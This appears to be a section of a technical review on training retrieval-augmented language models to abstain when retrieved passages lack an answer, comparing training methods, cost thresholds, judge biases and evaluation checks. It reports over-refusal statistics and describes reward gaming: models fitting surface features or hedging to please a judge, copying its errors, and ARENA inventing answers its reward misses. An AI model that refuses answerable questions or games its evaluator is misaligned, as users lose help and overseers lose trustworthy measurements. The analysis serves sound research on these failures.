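The passages in the training data can change where over-refusal appears. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, compared two kinds of supervised training in September 2025, using Qwen 2.5 7B:

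- **R-tuning** finds questions that the model gets wrong without passages and trains it to answer "I don't know" to them.
- **In-context fine-tuning** adds passages to the training examples. One version used only irrelevant passages, with the correct answer as the target if the model already knew it and "I don't know" if it didn't. Another used only helpful passages and always gave the answer. A third combined the first version with examples that mixed helpful and irrelevant passages.

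Each test question came with ten passages, which were either all irrelevant or included one that held the answer. Zhou and colleagues define over-refusal as abstaining on a question that the model could answer without passages. The last column instead gives abstentions as a share of all questions. In the tests that column covers, one passage always held the answer, so all of these abstentions were unnecessary.

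| Training | Over-refusal, all passages irrelevant | Over-refusal, one good passage | All abstentions, one good passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 0% | 0% |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | 6.6% | 7.0% |
| In-context, irrelevant passages | 27.0% | 17.1% | 23.0% |
| In-context, helpful passages | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| In-context, combined | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |

R-tuning nearly doubled over-refusal when all the retrieved passages were irrelevant. It had trained the model to abstain but not to ignore bad passages, and the model also became less able to use its own knowledge. Training with irrelevant passages reduced over-refusal in that condition, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that in-context fine-tuning helps.

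But the same version did worst when one passage held the answer. It had learned to ignore the passages and decide from memory whether to abstain, so it abstained on many questions it couldn't answer from memory, even when a passage contained the answer. For most RAG systems, this is the more serious failure. The combined version avoided it but had hardly learned to abstain, doing so on only 6.0% of questions when all the passages were irrelevant.

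The first column shows a fault only if the service accepts answers from memory. The last column shows a fault either way.

### When abstaining is the right choice

Among the models in RefusalBench, those that over-refused less usually over-answered more, so developers often have to choose between the two errors. Costs give a way to make that choice. Let a correct answer cost nothing, an abstention cost A and a wrong answer cost W. If an answer has probability p of being correct, giving it costs (1 − p) × W on average. Abstaining is cheaper when

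(1 − p) × W > A, which is the same as p < 1 − A/W.

Take two applications, again with illustrative costs and with an abstention counting as 1.

| Application | Cost of a wrong answer | Answer only if p is above | Average cost of answering at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa advice | 20 | 95% | 4.0 |
| Film trivia | 2 | 50% | 0.4 |

If the model has an 80% chance of being right, it should abstain on the visa question, because the expected penalty is 4 for answering and 1 for abstaining. It should answer the trivia question, because the expected penalty for answering is 0.4, which is less than the 1 for abstaining. Abstaining at the same confidence is therefore sensible in the visa service but over-cautious in the trivia service.

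The harm from an abstention or a wrong answer also depends on what the user can do next. An abstention does little harm if a human adviser can take over within minutes, but more if the user has a deadline at midnight and nobody is on duty. A wrong answer does less harm if the user can easily check it against a linked source. If abstaining is as harmful as being wrong, the model should always answer.

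Standard DPO doesn't weigh the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of an unnecessary refusal. It applies the same loss function to every pair, so how readily the trained model abstains depends on its behaviour before DPO, the mix of pairs and the errors in their labels. A developer could change the mix for each application, but would have to retrain the model each time.

### What an F1 score hides

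Abstention F1 can't show which model suits an application, because it counts over-refusals and over-answers equally:

F1 = 2 × proper abstentions / (2 × proper abstentions + over-refusals + over-answers).

In a simplified example, two models are tested on the same 100 questions, 60 with sufficient evidence and 40 without. Any answer they give is correct if the evidence is sufficient and wrong if it is not.

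| Model | Proper abstentions | Over-refusals | Over-answers | Abstention F1 | Cost for visa advice | Cost for film trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 24 | 6 | 16 | 68.6 | 350 | 62 |
| Cautious | 36 | 29 | 4 | 68.6 | 145 | 73 |

The two models have identical F1 scores, but the cautious one is much better for visa advice and the bold one is better for trivia. A service that declined all 100 questions would have a total penalty of 100, so under this scoring neither model should give visa advice on its own.

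Divide-Then-Align looks worse under the same calculation. Out of 100 questions, Llama 2 7B gave about 54 wrong answers before training, and 22 wrong answers and 36 abstentions afterwards. If an abstention carries a penalty of 1, the trained model has a lower total penalty than the original when the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 1.1. Its total is lower than that of a model that declines every question only when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 2.9. The training is therefore worthwhile only in a fairly narrow range, which doesn't include the visa example.

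An F1 score for answers can hide a model's failure to abstain. Katerenchuk and colleagues calculate theirs only on answerable questions, so it doesn't penalise a model for answering unanswerable ones. The version with their highest score, 0.972, almost never abstained. Developers should separately report how often a model answers and abstains on each type of question, then weigh those results by how much each kind of error matters in the intended service.

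### Setting the threshold after training

A developer can also leave the model's weights alone and decide afterwards which answers to show. Joren and colleagues call this selective generation and tested it on models from 2024. It combines two signals:

1. **Sufficiency.** FLAMe labels the passages as sufficient or insufficient.
2. **Confidence.** The answering model estimates how likely its answer is to be correct. For open models, Joren and colleagues sampled 20 responses and asked the model five times whether an answer was right. For proprietary models, where that many calls would be expensive, they asked for the two most likely answers with a probability for each and kept the more probable one.

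A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, was then trained to predict from the two signals which answers would be wrong. The system withholds an answer if the answer's score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers, but usually makes the remaining answers more accurate. The developer can set different thresholds for visa advice and trivia without retraining the answering model.

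Joren and colleagues compared using confidence alone with using confidence and the sufficiency label together. On HotpotQA, adding the label improved accuracy on answered questions by more than 10 percentage points for Gemma 2 27B at its most selective settings. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was more than 5 points when the system answered about 70% of questions. Adding the label did not help Gemma on Musique, where its overall accuracy was only 18.4% and the regression gave the label no weight.

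A threshold also makes the judge's mistakes less damaging. A wrong "insufficient" label reverses a preference pair in training, but in selective generation it only lowers the score, and a confident answer can still exceed the threshold. Abstaining whenever the judge labels the passages "insufficient" would remove this protection and discard the many correct answers that models give even when the passages are insufficient.

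The developer needs to test the threshold on questions like those the service will receive. The cost formula applies directly only if scores match actual accuracy, so that, for example, about 80% of answers scored 0.8 are correct. Otherwise, the developer can try several thresholds on a labelled sample and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

A model's confidence is least reliable when all the retrieved passages are irrelevant, which is when abstention matters most. Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 responses from a Llama model and used how much they agreed as the model's confidence. They measured the error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). The score was 0.026 when one of ten passages contained the answer and 0.192 when all ten were irrelevant.

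They also tried uncertainty thresholds on Qwen 2.5 7B with only irrelevant passages. A single threshold made over-refusal much worse. Their two-stage method first uses the model's uncertainty with and without passages to estimate whether it can answer correctly, then applies the threshold only to questions it seems unable to answer. Each cell gives over-refusal, then overall accuracy, which counts correct answers and proper abstentions.

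| Earlier training | No threshold | Single threshold | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% / 29.0% | 77.0% / 43.7% | 28.2% / 52.3% |
| In-context, irrelevant passages | 27.0% / 62.0% | 46.2% / 67.3% | 17.6% / 72.9% |
| In-context, helpful passages | 0% / 40.0% | 24.3% / 68.3% | 10.6% / 69.7% |

The model in the last row was never trained to abstain. With the two-stage threshold, it over-refused less than the model that was, and its accuracy was only 3.2 points lower. In this test, a developer could therefore have got most of the benefit without abstention training, but the test did not cover passages that contain part of the answer.

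An abstention threshold doesn't improve a model's ability to interpret retrieved passages. If the model fails to infer a library's closing time from its opening hours, withholding the wrong answer prevents harm but doesn't help the user. If the judge makes the same mistake, its label will also lower the score of a correct answer. Withholding the whole answer discards any supported part, which the model could have kept by flagging only what was uncertain.

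A threshold also cannot easily undo over-refusal that training has already caused. It can replace an answer with an abstention, but it cannot recover an answer when the model has produced only "I don't know". The system would have to prompt the model again and require an answer, and training may have made that answer worse. A developer who plans to set a threshold later should therefore start with a model that answers too often.

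## What happens when a model is optimised against its judge

Preference training rewards a model for agreeing with its judge, but the developer wants it to detect when evidence is missing. The model may increase its reward by learning surface features of examples with insufficient evidence, hedging every response, or copying the judge's standard for sufficient evidence. Experiments have shown the first of these, while the other two are inferred mostly from the incentives.

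Surface features are a risk because developers often build the examples with insufficient evidence themselves. If those examples contain off-topic passages, the model can learn to abstain when the topic doesn't match, which won't help when a search returns the right page but the page lacks the needed fact. The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose model abstained on almost every multi-hop question after mismatched training, even when it was given all the information it needed.

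A model can score higher by hedging if the judge rewards a response for pointing out a gap in the passages but doesn't penalise needless warnings. Asked when a library closes, the model could then score well with "It closes at 7 pm, though the passages may be incomplete", whether or not the passages give the library's hours. Trust-Align and Divide-Then-Align count complete abstentions, so their tests wouldn't detect a rise in such warnings.

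A model can also learn to miss what its judge misses, such as a closing time that has to be worked out, but neither the Trust-Align nor the Divide-Then-Align study traced a particular mistake from the labels to the trained model.

### Fixed pairs and online training

With a fixed set of pairs, the developer collects the responses and verdicts once, before training. In online training, the model writes new responses during training and the judge or reward rule scores them. Developers can also repeat preference training in rounds, building new pairs from the latest model's responses each time.

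Fresh responses from the model being trained help when the judge is right, because training can correct the mistakes the model makes now. Trust-Align's rejected responses all came from Llama 2, regardless of which model was being trained. But fresh responses also give training more chances to reinforce the judge's errors. Suppose the judge wrongly favours a vague response that the model gives 2% of the time. A fixed set would contain few examples of it. If each round of training multiplied the odds of that response by four, its share would rise to 8%, then 25%, then 57%. The judge would be no worse than before, but it would make more errors because the model would produce far more of the responses it misjudges.

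Those numbers are illustrative. Zhang and colleagues trained online, but their labels came from how they built the passages, so their results don't show how fast a sufficiency judge's errors would compound.

Online training can also teach useful abstention. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* describes a reward of one for a response that is entirely correct when checked against retrieved evidence, and zero for anything else. In open-ended writing, training with this reward cut the hallucination rate of Qwen3 models by 39.3%, more than supervised training or a graded reward did. On short questions, the models learned to say "I don't know". However, the reward measures factual accuracy and doesn't measure whether a given set of passages is sufficient.

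### GRACE: rewards from annotated passages

*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains online without a sufficiency judge. It uses HotpotQA and QASPER (questions about scientific papers), in which people had already marked the supporting passages and key sentences.

For each question, five methods each supply a set of five passages. Three are ordinary search methods, one supplies the supporting passages directly and one picks at random. Zhao and colleagues randomly assign half of each method's sets to be sufficient, and add any missing supporting passages. They replace every supporting passage in the other half with distractors. Each method has its own random split, so the same question can appear both with and without its evidence.

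Zhao and colleagues compared the full method with a simpler way of building the training data, which gave half the questions only supporting passages and the other half only distractors. After training on the simpler data, Qwen3-4B recognised insufficient evidence on 59.8% of HotpotQA's unanswerable questions, compared with 66.2% for the full method. Its quoted evidence also matched the marked sentences much less closely (45 against 70 out of 100). They argue that the simpler data teach superficial patterns. The results fit that explanation, but the difference in abstention is only 13 of 204 questions, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test which patterns the model had learned.

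The model must label each response as either based on quoted evidence or drawn from its own knowledge because the evidence is insufficient. A response with the second label may still offer an answer, which is similar to naming Kaepernick's team while warning that the passages don't name it. Zhao and colleagues count these responses as abstentions.

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 |
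| Right format, wrong decision about the evidence | 0.5 |
| Correctly marks the evidence as insufficient | 1.5 |
| Correctly treats the evidence as sufficient | 1.5, plus a score for the quoted evidence and the answer |

The extra score measures word overlap with the marked evidence and the gold answer, so a wrong answer can still score highly. If the gold answer is "It closes at 7 pm", then "It closes at 5 pm" shares four of its five words and would get an overlap score of 0.8.

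The model writes eight responses to each question, and training compares each reward with the group's:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the evidence is insufficient, and six of eight responses treat it as sufficient while two correctly mark it as insufficient. The six each have an advantage of −0.58 and the two each have +1.73, so the correct decision becomes more likely. If all eight are wrong, each earns 0.5 and the model learns nothing from that question about abstaining. Zhao and colleagues left out the usual safeguard against such groups because their reward is graded, but it is graded only when the evidence is sufficient.

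The table shows the results when a single search method supplied three passages per question. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had no part in the training, judged the responses. Each cell gives the share of answerable questions the model answered correctly, then the share of unanswerable questions where it signalled that evidence was missing.

| Model | QASPER | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, three examples in the prompt | 78.8% / 42.2% | 89.5% / 60.8% |
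| Qwen3-4B, Trust-Align | 36.8% / 61.0% | 11.5% / 96.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, ARENA | 73.5% / 20.7% | 90.5% / 38.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 74.3% / 74.9% | 91.6% / 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three examples in the prompt | 70.6% / 30.7% | 27.4% / 89.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRACE | 70.1% / 74.5% | 88.9% / 44.6% |

ARENA, an earlier reinforcement learning method, provides the clearest case of a model that satisfies its reward while getting worse at abstaining. According to Zhao and colleagues, the model invents an answer when evidence is missing because the reward doesn't account for that case. Trust-Align had the opposite problem on HotpotQA, where it abstained far too often. Neither method's comparison with GRACE is quite fair, because GRACE was trained and tested on the same datasets, while the other two used their own training data.

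GRACE's results are mixed. On QASPER, abstention improved greatly for both models. On HotpotQA, Qwen's gain over the prompt was 11 questions, and Llama lost half of its abstentions but became much better at answering. Zhao and colleagues report one run of each experiment.

They also trained a model on one dataset, tested it on the other, and concluded that it generalises well. But with the same search method as in the table, it recognised insufficient evidence on 59.3% of HotpotQA's unanswerable questions, slightly less than the untrained model did when given three examples. So training on one dataset seems not to have improved abstention on the other.

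### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also favour responses because of the model that wrote them. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models respond to 596 prompts and then score all 5,364 responses. Three people also rated each response. These ratings matter because a judge that scores its own work highly may simply have written better responses. In simplified form, the analysis was

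judge's score = judge's general leniency + β × human score + γ if the response is its own + λ if it comes from a related model.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own responses higher scores than the human ratings warranted, and judges in both families also favoured related models. Llama 3 8B scored its own responses unusually harshly, especially on faithfulness to the source. These effects were small, typically about the size of the 0.02-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.

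This bias can't directly affect a sufficiency label, because the judge reads only the question and the passages. It could matter if the judge had also edited the passages, as in RefusalBench, where models often rated their own items differently from others'. When one model writes both an answer and an abstention, any bias toward that model applies to both and cancels out, but this isn't so if a model related to the judge wrote the chosen response and another model wrote the rejected one, or if the judge compares two finished systems. The study didn't test abstentions, and its judges date from 2023 and 2024.

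### Judges that keep to their own definition

Evidence from safety judging suggests that a judge's labels may not change when a developer rewrites the definition of "sufficient". In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 judges to classify prompts as safe or unsafe under different written policies. Under one altered policy, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even neutral information about a sensitive subject was unsafe.

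Under altered safety policies, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on 779 prompts in four languages, when they should have changed more than 15%. They were also about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one, so they were probably relying on what they had learned in training. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed every mention of safety, the judges followed the altered policies more than twice as well, so they had evidently understood the instructions.

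Extra information helped mainly when a judge knew little about the subject. Explaining slang and events from after July 2024 raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. Similar explanations did not consistently help on the multilingual prompts, most of which the judges probably already understood.

Developers train models heavily on safety, so the models' judgements about it may be unusually fixed. Whether their judgements about sufficiency are equally fixed is untested, but a developer could easily check. The passage that gives Virginia 41 state parks should be insufficient under a gold-answer definition and sufficient under a plausible-answer one. If a judge returns the same label under both, it isn't following the definitions. The developer could then try replacing "sufficient" and "insufficient" with neutral labels such as "A" and "B".

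### Why a shared judge hides its errors

If the same judge labels the training data and the test data, the model gets credit for copying the judge's mistakes. Suppose a test has 60 questions with sufficient evidence and 40 without. The judge's only errors are on 12 of the 60, which require an inference and which it labels insufficient. Model A has learned to abstain on exactly the 52 questions the judge labels insufficient, while Model B abstains only on the 40 that lack sufficient evidence.

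| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall, judge's labels | 100% | 77% |
| Abstention precision, judge's labels | 100% | 100% |
| Abstention recall, human labels | 100% | 100% |
| Abstention precision, human labels | 77% | 100% |

The judge's labels make Model A look better than Model B, although Model A over-refuses on 12 questions and Model B makes no mistakes. More test questions wouldn't fix this. Asking the judge several times with different prompts, as ConsJudge does, wouldn't help either if the judge made the same mistake each time.

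Rules can create the same problem. GRACE uses annotated passages to determine which questions count as answerable in both training and testing. If the annotators overlooked another passage that gives the answer, the model would earn credit for abstaining on that question in both.

### Checks outside the training judge

| Check | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, mostly on hard-to-interpret cases | Missed inferences that the model has copied | Kinds of question outside the sample |
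| A test judge from another family | Mistakes peculiar to the training judge | Mistakes both judges make |
| The same question with its supporting passage changed | Abstention that depends on the type of question | Clues left by the editing |
| A judge that may retrieve more or abstain | Labels the judge is unsure of | Confident mistakes |

Human labels are the best check on the judge's judgements of whether evidence is sufficient, but a random sample contains few of the cases that matter most, where the evidence is hard to interpret. If 15% of questions are hard in this way, 200 random labels will include about 30 of them. If the judge gets six of those wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate on hard cases runs from 10% to 37%. With 20 mistakes in 100 hard cases, the interval narrows to 13–29%. If hard cases are oversampled to reach that number, the developer should weight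 hard and other cases by their real shares when estimating the overall error rate.

For the second judge, the developer should choose a model from a different family and first compare it with the human labels. When no human ratings are available, Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend a panel from several families. The developer can also use disagreement within the panel to choose which cases to send to a person. Similarly, the system in Rushdi, Khan and Akengin's *When the Model Shouldn't Cite* checks quotations from Islamic scripture with seven sets of model outputs and abstains when they disagree too much.

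Retrieval scores can also provide a check without a language model as judge. Veselý (2026), in *Methods for Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification*, uses them to estimate whether a search has succeeded. On 14,514 queries over visual documents, this estimate ranked successful searches above failed ones 85.6% of the time, compared with 64.9% for a locally run judge. It is a useful second signal, though a page with a high score may still lack the detail the user needs.

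### A judge that may retrieve more or abstain

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a judge that decides whether an answer is correct without seeing a reference answer. If the judge's uncertainty is below a first threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise, the system searches the web, gives the judge the top three results and asks again. If the judge's uncertainty is then above a second threshold, it abstains.

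The developer sets the thresholds on examples with known labels. For any pair of thresholds, the method counts the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, then calculates a 95% confidence upper limit on the true error rate among accepted verdicts. With no errors, the limit is 13.9% for 20 accepted verdicts and 3.0% for 100.

It depends on several assumptions:

- The labelled examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases the judge will see in use.
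- The thresholds are fixed before anyone looks at those examples.
- The task, the judge and the model under test stay the same.
- Retrieval may return different pages, but the error rate of the verdicts based on them stays the same.

The main experiments violate the second assumption, because they choose the pair of thresholds that accepts the most verdicts on the labelled examples. Average error rates were still within the target in every configuration. Badshah and colleagues also tested a stricter version that corrects for the search over thresholds. The table shows how many verdicts the system accepted without and with this correction when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers.

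| Dataset | Error limit of 10% | Error limit of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63% / 1% | 100% / 93% |
| Natural Questions | 2% / 0% | 82% / 5% |
| PopQA | 87% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| HotpotQA | 4% / 0% | 74% / 30% |

The correction is very cautious, so a better method would probably accept more verdicts. Even so, a developer who needs few errors and a strict guarantee would have to send most of them to people.

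The fourth assumption held in one test. Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA about three months later. More than half of the pages were different by their overlap measure, but the average error rates stayed within their targets.

The benefit of retrieval is less certain than the paper suggests. On HotpotQA, with a limit of 20%, the same judge accepted 5% of verdicts without the second step and 74% with it. Badshah and colleagues attribute the increase to the retrieved evidence, but their table also shows that the judge accepted 57% when the second prompt contained no evidence. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the change of prompt.

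Another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced the "known" labels by comparing each answer with a reference. The guarantee therefore limits disagreement with that model's labels, even where those labels are wrong. It also covers only the average over all accepted verdicts, so hard-to-interpret cases could have a much higher error rate. Badshah and colleagues found cases in which the judge rejected a correct answer even though the evidence was present, sometimes because the wording didn't match.

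The threshold method could apply to sufficiency labels if the developer had human labels for setting the threshold. The retrieval step is harder to transfer. If a web search finds the library's closing time, the original passages still don't contain it, but a judge that has seen the answer may decide that they do. New evidence can show that the system should search again, but it shouldn't change the label for the original passages.

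Deciding when to search again is also a separate problem from deciding when to abstain. *Reject or Refine?* (2026) tested whether one signal could guide both decisions. Simple signals based on the model's token probabilities were barely better than chance at identifying questions that retrieval could help answer, and they never led the system to abstain. A judge that can choose either option therefore needs to be tested both on cases where the search missed an answer in the collection and on cases where the collection doesn't contain the answer.
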